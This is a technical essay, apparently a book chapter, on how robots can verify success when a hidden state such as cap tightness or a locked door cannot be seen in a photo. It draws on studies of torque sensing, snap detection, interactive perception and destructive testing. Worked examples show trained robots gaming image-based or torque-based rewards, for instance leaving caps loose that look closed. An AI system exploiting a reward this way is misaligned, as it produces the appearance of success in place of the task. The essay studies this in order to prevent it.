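A person comparing photographs of the work of the two trained robots in the table would choose the robot that leaves most of its caps loose. The robot rewarded for tightness scores 0.742 when measured by tight caps and 0.796 when measured by closed-looking caps, an evaluation error of 0.054. The robot rewarded for looks scores 0.190 and 0.948, an error of 0.758. Its score for tight caps is 0.552 lower, but its evaluation error is 0.704 higher, so it scores higher on closed-looking caps.

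Suppose the engineers know exactly what the person sees and believes. Could they then work out what the person wants and train on that? Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes succeeds, but that in other cases an ambiguity remains that no amount of feedback removes. With the cap, choices between pictures reveal only the average value

$$b\,V(\text{tight}) + (1-b)\,V(\text{loose}).$$

If $b$ is 0.5, a person who values tight caps at 1 and loose ones at 0 makes the same choices as someone who values them the other way round. The first person could say that they want tight caps, but the engineers would still need a way to measure tightness before they could reward it.

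In four small simulated cases where ordinary training on feedback went wrong, Lang and colleagues tested whether it helped to account for what the user could see. Doing so led to the best policy in three cases, but in the fourth the feedback left the ambiguity unresolved. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that the feedback would leave the ambiguity unresolved there too.

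*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recommends giving the reward model only the observations that the person rating the outcome saw. Suppose people rated bottles from photographs, but engineers gave the model the gripper's torque readings as well. The ratings wouldn't depend on tightness, so the model would learn that torque doesn't matter as long as the cap looks closed. Withholding the readings prevents this error, but it doesn't reveal which caps are tight.

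*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, found in a human study that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. With aliased caps, better-informed raters would have a $b$ closer to the true share of tight caps, but they would still apply the same $b$ to every cap that looks closed.

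*RLHS* (2025) attributes the problem more broadly to people's uncertainty about what they are seeing and what will happen next. It proposes *hindsight simulation*, in which people give feedback after seeing the simulated consequences. A rater who saw the bottle leak in a bag could easily mark the cap as loose. But simulating the leak for a particular bottle would require knowing how hard its cap presses on the seal.

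## Do touch, sound or a record of the whole attempt settle the question?

A record of the whole attempt can settle some outcomes that a final photograph cannot. A robot tightening a cap grips, presses and twists it, and passive sensors can record the forces, sounds and joint movements without any extra action. If that record shows whether the cap is tight, nobody needs to test it afterwards.

The tower of blocks is the best case for this view. A heavy block loads the arm when the robot lifts it, and the robot has a record of where it put each block. Together these give the order of the weights in the tower, which is why stacking improved so much when Huang and colleagues added the lifted weights to the demonstrations. The lock is nearly as good a case, since a robot given the latch's starting position can track the latch through the movement of the handle. The cap is harder, because the hidden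 quantity is a force that the robot can measure only through friction.

### Torque, clicks and sudden drops in force

A cap turns easily until its liner meets the rim, and then the torque rises with every degree. The foam-lined cap from the earlier calculation builds up 130 N of clamping force over the last 39 degrees and ends at a torque of 1.6 N·m. If the robot stops 15 degrees short, the torque reaches only about 1.0 N·m. The fully tightened cap and the under-tightened one differ by less than a pixel in the image but by almost 40 percent in torque, which a force sensor in the robot's wrist can easily measure.

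Torque alone can mislead, though. A cap that goes on tilted may *cross-thread*, which means its thread cuts across the thread on the neck instead of following it. The cap then jams, and the torque reaches 1.6 N·m while the liner is still clear of the rim on one side. A robot that stops at a set torque would count this as a tight cap. Recording the angle as well helps, because a cross-threaded cap reaches the torque too early, perhaps after a quarter of a turn instead of more than a full one. But the angle readings can also mislead, because if the gripper slips, the robot's joints turn further than the cap does. A camera may help too, since a cross-threaded cap sits crooked.

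Even a perfect curve of torque against angle doesn't determine the clamping force. Let $\theta$ be the angle turned since the liner met the rim, $p$ the drop per full turn, $k$ the stiffness of the liner, and $c$ the torque needed per newton of clamping force, which depends mostly on friction. Then

$$F = k\,p\,\frac{\theta}{360^\circ}, \qquad T = c\,F = c\,k\,p\,\frac{\theta}{360^\circ}.$$

The torque depends on $c$ and $k$ only through their product. A cap with twice the $c$ and half the stiffness therefore gives the same torque at every angle, but presses on the rim with 65 N instead of 130 N. State aliasing thus occurs in a force sensor too. This variation in friction is realistic, since the two liners in Pisuchpen's thesis differed by about a factor of two in $c$. An engineer who knows the type of cap can measure $c$ in advance, and the torque record is then good evidence, apart from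 bottle-to-bottle differences such as a wet rim.

The record also ends when the robot lets go, so no reading in it can show how much clamping force the cap then loses as its liner relaxes. An engineer can allow for the average loss, but not for a particular liner that relaxes more than most.

Clicks and sudden drops in force come from parts that bend and then spring free. When a door closes, the edge of the frame pushes the spring bolt back, and the bolt clicks as it jumps into its hole. But if the door bounces off the frame before the bolt reaches the hole, the bolt also springs out with a click, and the door is left ajar. The robot therefore needs the door's angle to tell whether the bolt went into the hole.

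A drop in force can show that a plug has lined up with its socket. *ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this drop to collect training data for connector insertion. The robot pressed the plug down until the force passed a threshold, slid it sideways towards the known position of the socket, and pushed it in once the force had fallen below a second threshold. The drop is reliable there because the socket's position is known. If it weren't, the plug could slide off the edge of the socket, which would also make the force drop.

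### Which sensors detect a snap?

Snap-fits should suit this approach, because the parts physically snap at the moment of success. Kumar and colleagues compared several sensors on about 500 insertion attempts, some of them failures, with objects including pen caps, USB-C plugs and lenses for glasses. They marked the snaps by hand and trained the same kind of small neural network on each sensor's readings. In the table, precision is the share of reported snaps that were real, and recall is the share of real snaps that the network reported.

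| Signal | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 92% | 84% |
| Force along the direction of insertion | 89% | 84% |
| Joint effort (torque in the robot's joints) | 88% | 83% |
| Accelerometer on the gripper | 81% | 80% |
| Contact microphone | 85% | 63% |
| Pressure pads in the fingers | 76% | 63% |
| Sideways force | 71% | 54% |

Joint velocity did best overall, and every robot arm already measures it. When the part snaps into place, resistance briefly disappears and the arm jerks forward.

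The microphone's low score is weak evidence against using sound. Kumar and colleagues used microphones that respond up to 20,000 Hz, but they recorded every signal only 100 times a second. That rate can represent vibrations only up to 50 Hz, so most of an audible click was lost. Placement also mattered. A microphone where the gripper met the parts picked up the snaps consistently, but one on the body of the gripper did not.

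These scores also came from data that the researchers had cut out around each snap. The same networks became unreliable on a continuous stream, where the snap may fall partly outside the half-second or so being examined. Kumar and colleagues then built SnapNet, a network that tracks how joint velocities change over time. On a Franka arm, it detected 87 of 90 snaps. On a second robot with more joint friction, which damps the jerk, it detected 62 of 75, and only 8 of 15 for the USB-C plug.

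Those hardware figures count only real snaps. To prevent false successes, an engineer needs to know how often SnapNet reports a snap that didn't happen, and the hardware tests don't give that rate. In the offline test, it made 10 false reports in 6,600 stretches of data without a snap. Even that low rate could matter, because the network runs 100 times a second and so has 300 chances to be wrong during a three-second approach. These chances overlap heavily, so one can't simply multiply the rate by 300. Kumar and colleagues warn that abrupt movements can look like snaps, and recommend checking for snaps only during the last part of a slow approach.

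A real snap doesn't always mean the job is finished either. A lid with four latches can snap at one corner and stay open at the other three, and Kumar and colleagues note that parts with several latches may need several detections. A brittle part that cracks also releases its stored energy suddenly, and the jerk might resemble a snap.

### Failures that the robot has already passed

In a June 2026 study, Bedi measured how much joint readings reveal about false successes. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot that hands over a cube in one task and puts a peg into a socket in the other. The objects' starting positions and angles varied slightly, as did their friction, so some attempts failed without anyone staging the failure. For each task, Bedi kept 500 attempts that a simple check of joint readings had marked as successful. According to the simulator's record, 238 of the cube transfers and 159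 of the insertions had failed.

One detector then received 39 statistics about the speeds of the arm joints over the whole attempt. Another received three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal and vertical position and its apparent size. On 150 attempts that the detectors hadn't trained on, the results were:

| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes confirmed |
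|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joints | 97% | 97% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 99% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | Joints | 65% | 81% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 94% | 99% |

The percentages imply that the joint readings detected 31 of 48 failed insertions and the image detected 45. The corresponding balanced accuracies are 0.73 and 0.96.

Bedi argues against taking the cube result at face value, as strong support for the objection that a record of the attempt is enough. The failed transfers changed the weight the arm was carrying, so the arm moved differently, and Bedi regards them as ordinary failures that a lax check had let through. In insertion, by contrast, the arm carries the peg whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

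The simulated sensors also had no noise. During the first 100 steps of a cube transfer, one measure of joint speed averaged 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This difference is useful only because the measure varied by just 0.001 or so within each group. By the earlier formula for two bell curves, a judge with only this measure could be right at most 69 percent of the time. Sensor noise with a spread of 0.01 would lower that limit to 52 percent. Bedi therefore treats both joint results as optimistic upper bounds.

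Another problem is that the difference appears at the start of an attempt, too early to be a trace of how the attempt ended. In the insertion task, the scripted controller steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path depended on how far Bedi had moved the peg, and that in turn affected the chance of success. The detector was probably predicting some failures from an awkward start. The same clue might not be present with a learned policy.

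The study used two tasks and a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown. Bedi also added force readings, which made no measurable difference.

The high score for vision also needs careful interpretation, because the failed pegs ended up away from the socket, where a camera could plainly see them. Three numbers about position and size were enough to find nearly all of these failures, which the joint readings didn't reveal. Bedi's study therefore doesn't cover a peg that looks seated but isn't, the case most like the loose cap. Bedi suggests a next experiment that comes closer, in which the object shifts inside the gripper without disturbing the arm.

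### Doing the task better and judging it better

Force and touch sensing help robots do contact-rich work. Xing and colleagues trained policies to insert three industrial connectors with clearances of a few hundredths of a millimetre. They started with a wrist camera, then added a force sensor, and then GelSight, a soft fingertip with a camera inside that films how its surface deforms.

| Connector | Camera | Camera and force | Camera, force and touch |
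|---|---|---|---|
| 4-position | 40.0% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| 6-position | 65.7% | 87.4% | 97.7% |
| 15-position | 70.4% | 93.2% | 100% |

These rates measure how often the plug was inserted, not whether the robot, or anyone reading its sensors, could tell a full insertion from a partial one. A policy may use touch to notice that the plug has caught on the left edge and move it right, yet still be unable to tell whether the last half millimetre went in. Something other than the policy then has to judge success. When Xing and colleagues collected their training data, they counted the plug as mated once the arm had moved below a set height. But if the plug slips back in the fingers, the arm can reach that height while the plug is still too high.

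The results show that the readings contain information about contact that the images lack or that the policy couldn't extract from the images. A judge could plausibly benefit from the readings too, but it would probably need examples of each connector. On three connectors that were absent from training, the policy with all the sensors succeeded in only 29, 36 and 67 percent of attempts. Ten demonstrations with one of these connectors raised the success rate on it from 36 to 90 percent.

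Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a similar gain from touch in *ReTac-ACT*. Their policy put a peg into a hole in 90 percent of 20 trials, compared with 20 to 40 percent for three policies without touch. But much of that difference arose in grasping the peg, before it reached the hole. The policy with touch grasped the peg every time, while the others did so in only 30 to 60 percent of trials. When the grasp succeeded, the best of the others inserted the peg about two thirds of the time.

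A direct test of whether the force record helps would give the same judge the same attempts with and without it, and compare the verdicts with a check of the true outcome. Navasardyan and colleagues didn't run this test. But most of their judges saw video of the whole attempt and still did poorly on assembly, so a longer visual record evidently wasn't enough for those judges.

### Rewards based on a history

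An engineer can compute the reward from a record of the whole attempt if the record contains evidence that the final image lacks. Krack and colleagues acknowledge that their own reward model is limited because it scores one moment at a time, so identical images get identical rewards even if the hidden states differ. They note that an image-based reward model can still be theoretically sound if it has a memory or can observe the entire attempt. The reward then depends on a belief about the hidden state instead of a single image.

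If $b(s)$ is the probability that the history gives to state $s$, and $R(s)$ is the reward the engineer would give if the state were visible, the natural reward is the average

$$r(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s).$$

Consider again the robot that leaves 5 percent of caps tight, 20 percent loose and 75 percent open. With a picture alone, every closed-looking cap has a 20 percent chance of being tight and earns 0.2. Now suppose that a torque sensor records a steep rise for 90 percent of tight caps and 10 percent of loose ones. A closed-looking cap with a steep rise is tight with probability

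$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = 0.69,$$

and one without it is tight with probability 0.03. Tight caps therefore earn more than loose ones on average. Training with the same penalty as before ($\beta = 0.25$) gives:

| Outcome | Before training | Rewarded by belief from the picture | Rewarded by belief from the picture and torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 5% | 8.5% | 36.3% |
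| Loose | 20% | 34.1% | 26.1% |
| Open | 75% | 57.4% | 37.6% |

Most of the closed caps are now tight. But the robot has also learned to produce more loose caps that show the same steep torque rise as tight ones, and these have gone from 2 percent of all attempts to 16 percent. Loose and tight caps with a steep rise receive the same reward, so training makes both more common. With a weaker penalty, nearly every cap would show a steep rise, and 31 percent of them would still be loose. If cross-threading were quicker than proper tightening, a robot trained without the penalty might learn to cross-thread. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that accuracy on existing records does not guarantee that a reward stays reliable once training drives the policy into new situations.

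A belief can also tell the robot when to stop, as Ling and colleagues showed with their ribbon cables. A touch sensor in the gripper records the forces during an insertion, and a neural network sorts the recording into one of seven positions: aligned, or off by one, two or three steps of 0.5 mm to either side. The network is right about 98 percent of the time. The robot keeps a probability for each position, shifts the probabilities when it moves the cable, and updates them with the network's output after every insertion. It stops when the probability of "aligned" reaches 0.999.

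Their published error rates show how this works. When the cable is aligned, the network reports "aligned" with probability 0.9636. It makes the same report with probability 0.0182 when the cable is one step to the right, and never for the other positions. If all seven positions are equally likely at the start, one report of "aligned" gives

$$\frac{0.9636}{0.9636 + 0.0182} = 0.981,$$

which isn't enough to stop. A second report after another insertion in the same place raises the probability to 0.9996, and the robot stops. The calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. A bent pin that misled the network once might well do so again.

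In 100 trials with this memory, every insertion that the robot declared complete was complete. In 100 trials without it, the robot stopped wrongly twice. This difference could easily be chance, and 100 successes are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 percent. The mechanism is still sound, and it prevents the robot from accepting one doubtful reading. But it isn't purely passive, because the robot performs a physical test when it repeats an apparently successful insertion to be surer.

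Success images can't train a reward of this kind, because a picture of a tight cap doesn't include a torque curve. The robot's own attempts do have torque curves, but a classifier would have none from the success examples to compare them with.

Somebody would have to record successful attempts from start to finish by steering the robot itself, because human fingers have no joint sensors and grip a cap differently from a robot. They would then have to check that each cap was tight. The classifier would also need loose caps labelled as loose, or it would learn only to tell the person's attempts from the robot's. According to Robohub's *End to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, example images often make a task easy to specify, but recording and labelling whole attempts would remove that advantage.

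### Extra instruments, simulators and marked objects

Engineers can also add a sensor for training and remove it afterwards. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with touch in *From Reach to Insert*, where a robot learned to put pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.05 mm. One network, the *actor*, receives only images and chooses the movements. A second, the *critic*, receives the touch readings and estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor learns from those estimates. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the finished policy runs on images alone.

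Meng and colleagues did not give the actor touch readings, because these depend on how the gripper holds the peg. For the critic, they averaged the readings just after each grasp and subtracted that baseline from later readings, which left mostly the changes caused by insertion. At the tightest clearance, the robot succeeded about two thirds of the time, and the largest force fell by 60 percent.

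Touch improved the learning, but a person still had to label each attempt by hand, giving 1 for a successful insertion and 0 otherwise. Training therefore requires both a touch sensor and a person's time for every attempt. The finished robot also can't feel whether a particular peg went in. It may fail less often, but it still can't detect a failure that looks the same as success to its camera.

A simulator can replace the person, because a program can read the exact state of every simulated object. Krack and colleagues relied on this when they trained policies. The simulator's record of success was the main reward, and their image-based model added guidance by giving the robot $\gamma\phi' - \phi$ at each step, where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the model's scores before and after the step and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. The robot gained from improving the score but couldn't keep collecting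 reward by staying in a state that looked good. The proof that such additions leave the best policy unchanged requires a score that depends on the true state, but their model's score depends on images.

Once the simulation exists, reading its state takes almost no extra work, but the simulation has to contain the relevant fact. *Physical AI* notes that a program can compute the distance between objects from their positions, whereas judging cleanliness needs other evidence. Many simulators would represent a cap as a rigid body on a hinge, with no liner to squeeze and so no clamping force to read. To model the liner, engineers must first measure its stiffness, friction and relaxation. The reward is also available only in the simulator, so when the trained robot closes a real bottle, its engineers still don't know whether that cap is tight.

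Finally, the designer of the object can make the hidden state visible. Mechanics often paint a line, called a *witness mark*, across a tightened bolt and the part beside it. If the bolt turns, the line breaks, and a camera can detect the break. The paint costs very little, but someone has to tighten the bolt correctly before painting it, since a line across a loose bolt looks just as straight. The mark also shows only rotation, so a bolt or cap that loses its clamping force without turning, as Pisuchpen's caps did, keeps an unbroken line.

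Some indicators respond to force instead. One kind of washer has small bumps that flatten when a bolt squeezes it hard enough, so the remaining gap shows the force. The bumps stay flat if the force later drops, so the washer records only the highest force so far. The button in a jam jar lid shows the current state, because it pops up as soon as the jar loses its vacuum. The coloured disc on a toilet door also moves with its bolt. A robot with an ordinary camera can use all of these indicators, as can a reward trained on success images. But somebody has to build the indicator into every object, and most bottles, doors and plugs in a home don't have one.

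## How does pushing or pulling on an object reveal what a picture cannot?

A physical test makes a hidden difference visible. When a robot turns the handle of a shut door and pulls, the door opens only if it is unlocked, so the same camera now records a different image in each case.

In the notation for states and observations, the probability of seeing $o$ after taking action $a$ in the hidden state $s$ is

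$$P(o \mid s, a) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a, s')\, O(s', a, o).$$

Looking at the door doesn't change its state, so its two hidden states keep producing the same images. Pulling on the door leads from each hidden state to a different next state $s'$. The highest balanced accuracy a judge can reach depends on how much the observations from the two states differ, so an engineer can raise it by choosing an action that makes them differ more, without changing the camera.

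### Experiments on machines

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what someone can learn about the inside of a machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) restates the problem for machines with a finite number of states. Each state shows an output, and in any given state, each input leads to exactly one next state.

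One of their examples is a machine with three states, $s$, $p$ and $q$. The first two show 0 and the third shows 1. An input $a$, which corresponds to the tug, moves the machine from $s$ to $p$, from $p$ to $q$, and from $q$ back to $s$. An observer who only looks can't tell $s$ from $p$. After one $a$, however, the machine shows 0 if it began in $s$ and 1 if it began in $p$.

In the theory, two states have the same *initial response* if they show the same output before any input. They have the same *total response* if every possible sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Calude and colleagues note that states with the same total response also have the same initial response, but the converse doesn't hold. Physical tests help distinguish pairs like $s$ and $p$, which look alike at first but respond differently to some input.

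It is easier to tell two known candidates apart than to identify a completely unknown state. Suppose a box has hidden states A, B and C, and two buttons. The left button flashes a lamp only if the box was in A, but pressing it also erases the difference between B and C. The right button flashes the lamp only if the box was in C, but pressing it erases the difference between A and B. Someone who knows that the box is in A or B can press the left button to find out which, and someone who knows that it is in B or C can press the right one. If someone who doesn't know the state at all presses the left button and the lamp stays dark, the box was in B or C, and they can't find out which without a second box that started in the same state. Pressing the right button first can leave them equally unable to tell A from B.

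In a lecture on testing, Yannakakis (2006) notes that a tester cannot always identify a machine's state, even if no two of its states are equivalent. If the tester can choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs, a computer can quickly determine whether any strategy always succeeds. If the tester must fix the whole sequence in advance, the question is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known for answering it.

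A robot checking its own work only has to tell success from failure, not identify the exact state. But one test may not catch every kind of failure. For example, a gentle twist in the opening direction turns a loose cap but may not move a cross-threaded one that has jammed.

### Handling things to perceive them

Roboticists call pushing or pulling an object to learn about it *interactive perception*. Bohg and colleagues give two reasons it works. First, exerting a force creates a signal that would not otherwise exist, such as the motion of a door. Second, a robot that knows what force it applied can predict the signal for each possible hidden state and compare those predictions with what happened.

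In their Lego example, somebody lifts the upper block straight off the lower one. A watching robot sees a straight vertical movement, which wrongly suggests a sliding joint between the blocks. A robot that pulls the blocks apart itself also feels how much force it takes to separate them.

Bohg and colleagues also describe an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people had to find a reference object among irregular shapes. They were right 49 percent of the time with a single image, 72 percent when they watched the objects rotate, and 99 percent when they could touch and turn them. This is good evidence that handling helps, but weaker evidence about aliasing, because a camera can record the differences in shape if it sees the objects from enough sides, and people who turn an object in their hands also choose their own views of it.

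Moving the camera is usually the easier first step. The review *Active Visual Perception* (2025) recommends physical interaction when camera movement can't safely supply the evidence and the expected information justifies the risk of disturbing the scene. In *Zero-shot Interactive Perception* (2026), a vision-language model can move a camera on the robot's wrist or push, grasp or lift an object. It continues until it can answer a question about the scene or reaches a step limit.

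### A tug on a door

The result of a test is often uncertain, because a gripper can slip or a lock can give way. Suppose that a robot manages to lock 70 percent of the doors it tries to lock. A tug, meaning that the robot turns the handle and pulls, opens an unlocked door 95 percent of the time and a locked one 1 percent of the time. (The robot has to turn the handle, since a door that is merely latched would hold against a plain pull.) Out of 1,000 doors, one would expect:

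| | Holds | Opens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | 693 | 7 | 700 |
| Unlocked | 15 | 285 | 300 |

If the door holds, the probability that it was locked is

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.99}{0.70 \times 0.99 + 0.30 \times 0.05} = \frac{693}{708} = 0.979.$$

If the door stays shut when the robot tugs it once, the chance that it is unlocked falls from 30 percent to about 2 percent. The tug distinguishes locked from unlocked doors with a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.50 for a picture of the shut door. If the door opens, there is still a 2.4 percent chance that it had been locked, but this hardly matters because the robot has to close and lock it anyway.

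A second tug multiplies in the same way, provided that its errors are independent of the first tug's:

$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.99^2}{0.70 \times 0.99^2 + 0.30 \times 0.05^2} = 0.999.$$

Whether the errors are independent depends on why an unlocked door sometimes holds. If the gripper slips on a random 5 percent of pulls, it will rarely slip twice in a row. But if 5 percent of the doors have a jammed hinge, the same doors hold on both tugs, and the second tug leaves the probability that the door is locked at 0.979. If jams account for four of the five percentage points and slips for the rest, two tugs raise it to 0.983. Even ten tugs would not raise it much further.

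Trying a different test may work better than repeating the same one. A bolt usually has a little room in its hole, so a locked door rattles by a millimetre or two when somebody pushes and pulls it, while a jammed door doesn't move at all. The rattle test can also be wrong, but a stiff hinge is less likely to make a door rattle like a locked one.

*I Won't Know Until I Try* (Yuan and Holladay, 2026) describes a robot that plans without probabilities. Its tasks include storing objects in drawers that may be locked, moving pens that may have run out of ink, and clearing away objects that may not move. The planner first assumes that each drawer will open. Because putting something into a drawer requires an openable drawer, the plan automatically includes pulling the handle beforehand. Two entries in the robot's memory record whether it has checked the drawer and whether the drawer opened. Without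 the first entry, the robot couldn't tell a locked drawer from one it hadn't tried, and might pull on the locked one forever.

Yuan and Holladay treat every result as certain, so the robot never repeats a test. With the figures above, it would make a wrong entry for 22 of every 1,000 doors. That error rate may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a mug left on the table, but less so when the robot is locking up for the night.

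Testing an object physically has side effects. A push that shows a can is movable also shifts it, sometimes into the path of a movement the robot has already planned. Lifting a bottle to find out whether it is empty leaves the robot holding it. So after each test, the robot looks at the scene again, removes the steps that no longer work, and plans a short sequence that leads into the remaining ones.

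### How hard to push

A test has to be strong enough to expose the failures but weak enough to leave the successes intact. Of the two towers of glued cubes, the one with the heavy cube at the bottom topples at 26.6 degrees, and the one with the heavy cube on top topples at 14.0 degrees. A push that tilts them by 10 degrees leaves both standing and one that tilts them by 30 degrees topples both, so only a tilt between 14.0 and 26.6 degrees can tell them apart.

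If the heavy cube could also be in the middle, a narrower range of tilts singles out the bottom-heavy tower. The middle-heavy tower topples at 18.4 degrees, so the robot has to aim between 18.4 and 26.6 degrees. A tilt of 16 degrees would topple only the top-heavy tower. If the robot's pushes vary with a standard deviation of 2 degrees and it only has to separate the top-heavy and bottom-heavy towers, it can aim at 20.3 degrees and get about one tower in 1,200 wrong. With the middle-heavy tower included, it would aim at 22.5 degrees and misjudge about one in 50 of the middle-heavy and bottom-heavy towers.

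When the success condition specifies what the object must withstand, it also determines how strong the test should be. A tower that must survive a 20-degree tilt should be tested by tilting it 20 degrees, plus a margin for the robot's imprecision.

The right strength is harder to find for the bottle cap because the obvious test, an opening twist, doesn't measure the success condition. The foam-lined cap that took 1.6 N·m to close would take about 1.4 N·m to open immediately afterwards, since the slope of the thread helps it turn in that direction. If the robot had stopped 15 degrees short, about 0.9 N·m would open it. A twist of 1.2 N·m therefore turns the loose cap but not the tight one. But the twist works mostly against friction, so a cap that had lost nearly half its clamping force without moving, as Pisuchpen's did, would probably pass too.

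Huang and colleagues propose turning the bottle upside down, which tests for leaks directly. The test is mild, though, because water 20 cm deep puts only about 2 kilopascals of pressure on the cap, whereas a fizzy drink in a warm room can exert several hundred. A cap that keeps in still water for ten seconds might still leak with a fizzy drink.

### Tests that undo what they check

Some tests disturb only failed results, while others also destroy successful ones. A tug leaves a properly locked door locked, and if an unlocked door swings open, no successful work is undone. But the surest way to measure the torque needed to open a bottle is to open it, and the surest way to measure how much force a crimped wire can withstand is to pull until it comes off.

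The packaging industry has long had a standard way to test how hard a cap is to unscrew. The *Standard Test Method for Application and Removal Torque* (1997), from the standards body ASTM, defines *removal torque* as the turning effort that unscrews a closure from its container. A technician holds the container in a torque meter and measures the torque needed to loosen the cap, applies a set torque, or does both.

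ASTM lists several uses for these measurements. Removal torque on fresh bottles shows how well a capping machine is working. Measured again after storage or a journey, it shows whether caps tend to loosen. The method also covers the force that breaks a hard plastic closure or strips the thread of a soft one, which helps an engineer determine how much force a non-destructive test can use without ruining good caps. None of these results certifies any bottle that goes on sale, because the technician has opened every bottle measured. Document Center's dealer listing, *ASTM-D3198 Standard Test Method for Application and Removal Torque*, dates the method's withdrawal to 2016. ASTM's *Standard Test Methods for Measurement of Torque Retention* (2024) is a related standard for measuring how well threaded closures keep their torque when the technician knows how tightly they were applied.

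The usual answer to destructive testing is to test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. The older ASTM method leaves the number of specimens to established statistical procedures. For a test that simply passes or fails each item, the arithmetic is discouraging. If a share $f$ of all caps is bad, the probability that $n$ random caps all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent shows how large $f$ could plausibly be after a perfect result:

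| Caps tested, none bad | Share of bad caps could still be |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A measured torque gives more information than a pass result. Suppose 30 caps need an average of 1.4 N·m to open, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If torques follow a bell curve, only about one cap in 30,000 would open below 1.0 N·m, which is four standard deviations below the average. That assumption may be wrong, because bad caps may have a separate cause, such as a worn gripper that occasionally slips, and 30 measurements could easily miss it.

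Sampling also provides a prior for the next bottle, but it can't identify which caps are loose. Sampling is enough for a factory deciding whether to adjust a machine, but a household robot that has just closed one bottle needs a test that leaves it closed. Destructive tests are less of a problem during training, since the robot has to open the bottle before its next attempt anyway.

Workers who assemble electrical wiring often push a terminal into its connector housing, listen for a click and then pull lightly on the wire. The pull shows that the locking tab has caught and resists that much force at that moment. To measure how much more the joint could take, workshops pull sample wires until they fail. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (2026) reports that a robot succeeded in 86 percent of 50 trials, where success meant that the cable was correctly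 locked into its housing, with complete engagement and no visible defects. A camera can check for visible defects, but the cable is locked in only if it would resist a pull.

Even a harmless test takes time, so a robot can save time by testing only the doubtful cases. In *Towards High Precision* (2025), a robot inserts a part of an injection device and classifies the insertion from the forces recorded during it. The robot runs a slower check of the part's height only when that classification is uncertain. This method depends on reliable uncertainty estimates, because a confident but wrong classification never triggers the height check.

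Sometimes a single action can both test an object's state and correct it. If the robot twists the cap in the closing direction with 1.6 N·m, a tight cap stays still and a loose one turns the missing 15 degrees. The robot can then tell which it was, and the cap ends up tight either way. Bohg and colleagues describe a method that takes this further and needs no sensors. A robot tilts a tray in a planned sequence until a part dropped on it must be lying in one known orientation, whatever its orientation was at the start. This requires a reliable model of how the part slides, just as the closing twist relies on the cap not being cross-threaded.

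### When no test separates two states

If no available action separates a success from a near-failure, the two may be the same for every purpose. Calude and colleagues make this idea precise for machines. Merging states that respond identically to every sequence of inputs produces the smallest machine that behaves like the original, and no one could detect the change from its inputs and outputs alone.

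*Predictive state representations* use probabilities to apply the same approach to objects whose responses are partly random. A *test* is a sequence of actions and the observations that might follow them, such as "turn the handle and pull; the door opens". Its prediction is the probability of those observations if somebody carries out those actions. The state consists only of a list of predictions, chosen so that the prediction for every other test can be calculated from them. For a system with $n$ hidden states, the list needs at most $n$ tests.

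For the door, one prediction is enough. If $b$ is the probability that it is locked, a tug opens it with probability

$$0.01\,b + 0.95\,(1-b),$$

which is 0.292 at first, when $b$ is 0.70. If a first tug fails to open the door, the prediction for the next one drops to 0.030 (again assuming independent errors). Anyone who knows this number can work out $b$, so the list loses nothing by never mentioning a bolt. Two locks that differ only in the colour of a spring deep inside have the same prediction for every test in the model, and the theory counts them as one state.

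A cap is "tight" if the bottle wouldn't leak under certain conditions, so in principle we can always tell a tight cap from a loose one by putting the bottle in those conditions. The same reasoning applies to stable towers. In both cases, the test may be slow, expensive or destructive.

Pushing or pulling may not be enough when a task depends on an object's past. Two sealed syringes may respond identically to everything a robot can do, although only one came from an approved supplier. A hospital may care about that difference even if both syringes work, so the robot needs a record of where each one came from. In a predictive state representation, the engineer would have to include that record, or the reward that depends on it, among the observations. Otherwise, both syringes would be represented by the same state.

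More often, the two states do differ in a way that matters, but the tests didn't cover the conditions of use. In the theory, whether two states count as the same depends on the list of actions. If the list contains only looking and a gentle twist, a fresh cap and one whose liner has relaxed may count as the same state. If it also includes a day on its side in a hot lorry, they count as different. Similarly, a bolt that has entered its hole by one millimetre may hold against a tug but not a kick, and a screw can resist a screwdriver today and still work loose after weeks of vibration.

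No quick test reproduces weeks of vibration, and a test that did would wear out the part being tested. Manufacturers can instead shake, heat or ship a sample of capped containers and then measure how tight the caps still are, as in ASTM's test for loosening during storage and shipment. They can learn this way that caps closed with a certain torque usually survive the journey. A robot that measures the torque can then rely on that finding, as long as its caps and journeys resemble those in the sample.

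## Can robots learn such tests and be trained on the results?

Robots can learn simple physical tests from examples, and the results can then serve as rewards. Huang and colleagues showed this with robots that learned to tug on a door, poke a tower of blocks and twist a valve. They call such a learned test an *interactive reward function*. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used physical probing to compute a reward directly, rather than to estimate an object's state. The work won the best paper award at the 2022 Conference on Robot Learning.

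### Learning a test from finished objects

The method changes what a person gives the robot. Instead of photographs of tightly closed bottles, the robot gets the bottles themselves, so it can twist or tip them and observe what happens. Training then has four steps. For the door, they are:

1. The robot trains on success examples that it can only look at, using the VICE method described earlier. This produces a classifier $D(o)$, which scores from 0 to 1 how much an observation resembles success. It also produces an initial task policy, which shuts the door but rarely locks it.
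2. The initial policy makes many attempts. The results, mostly doors that are shut but unlocked, serve as examples of failure.
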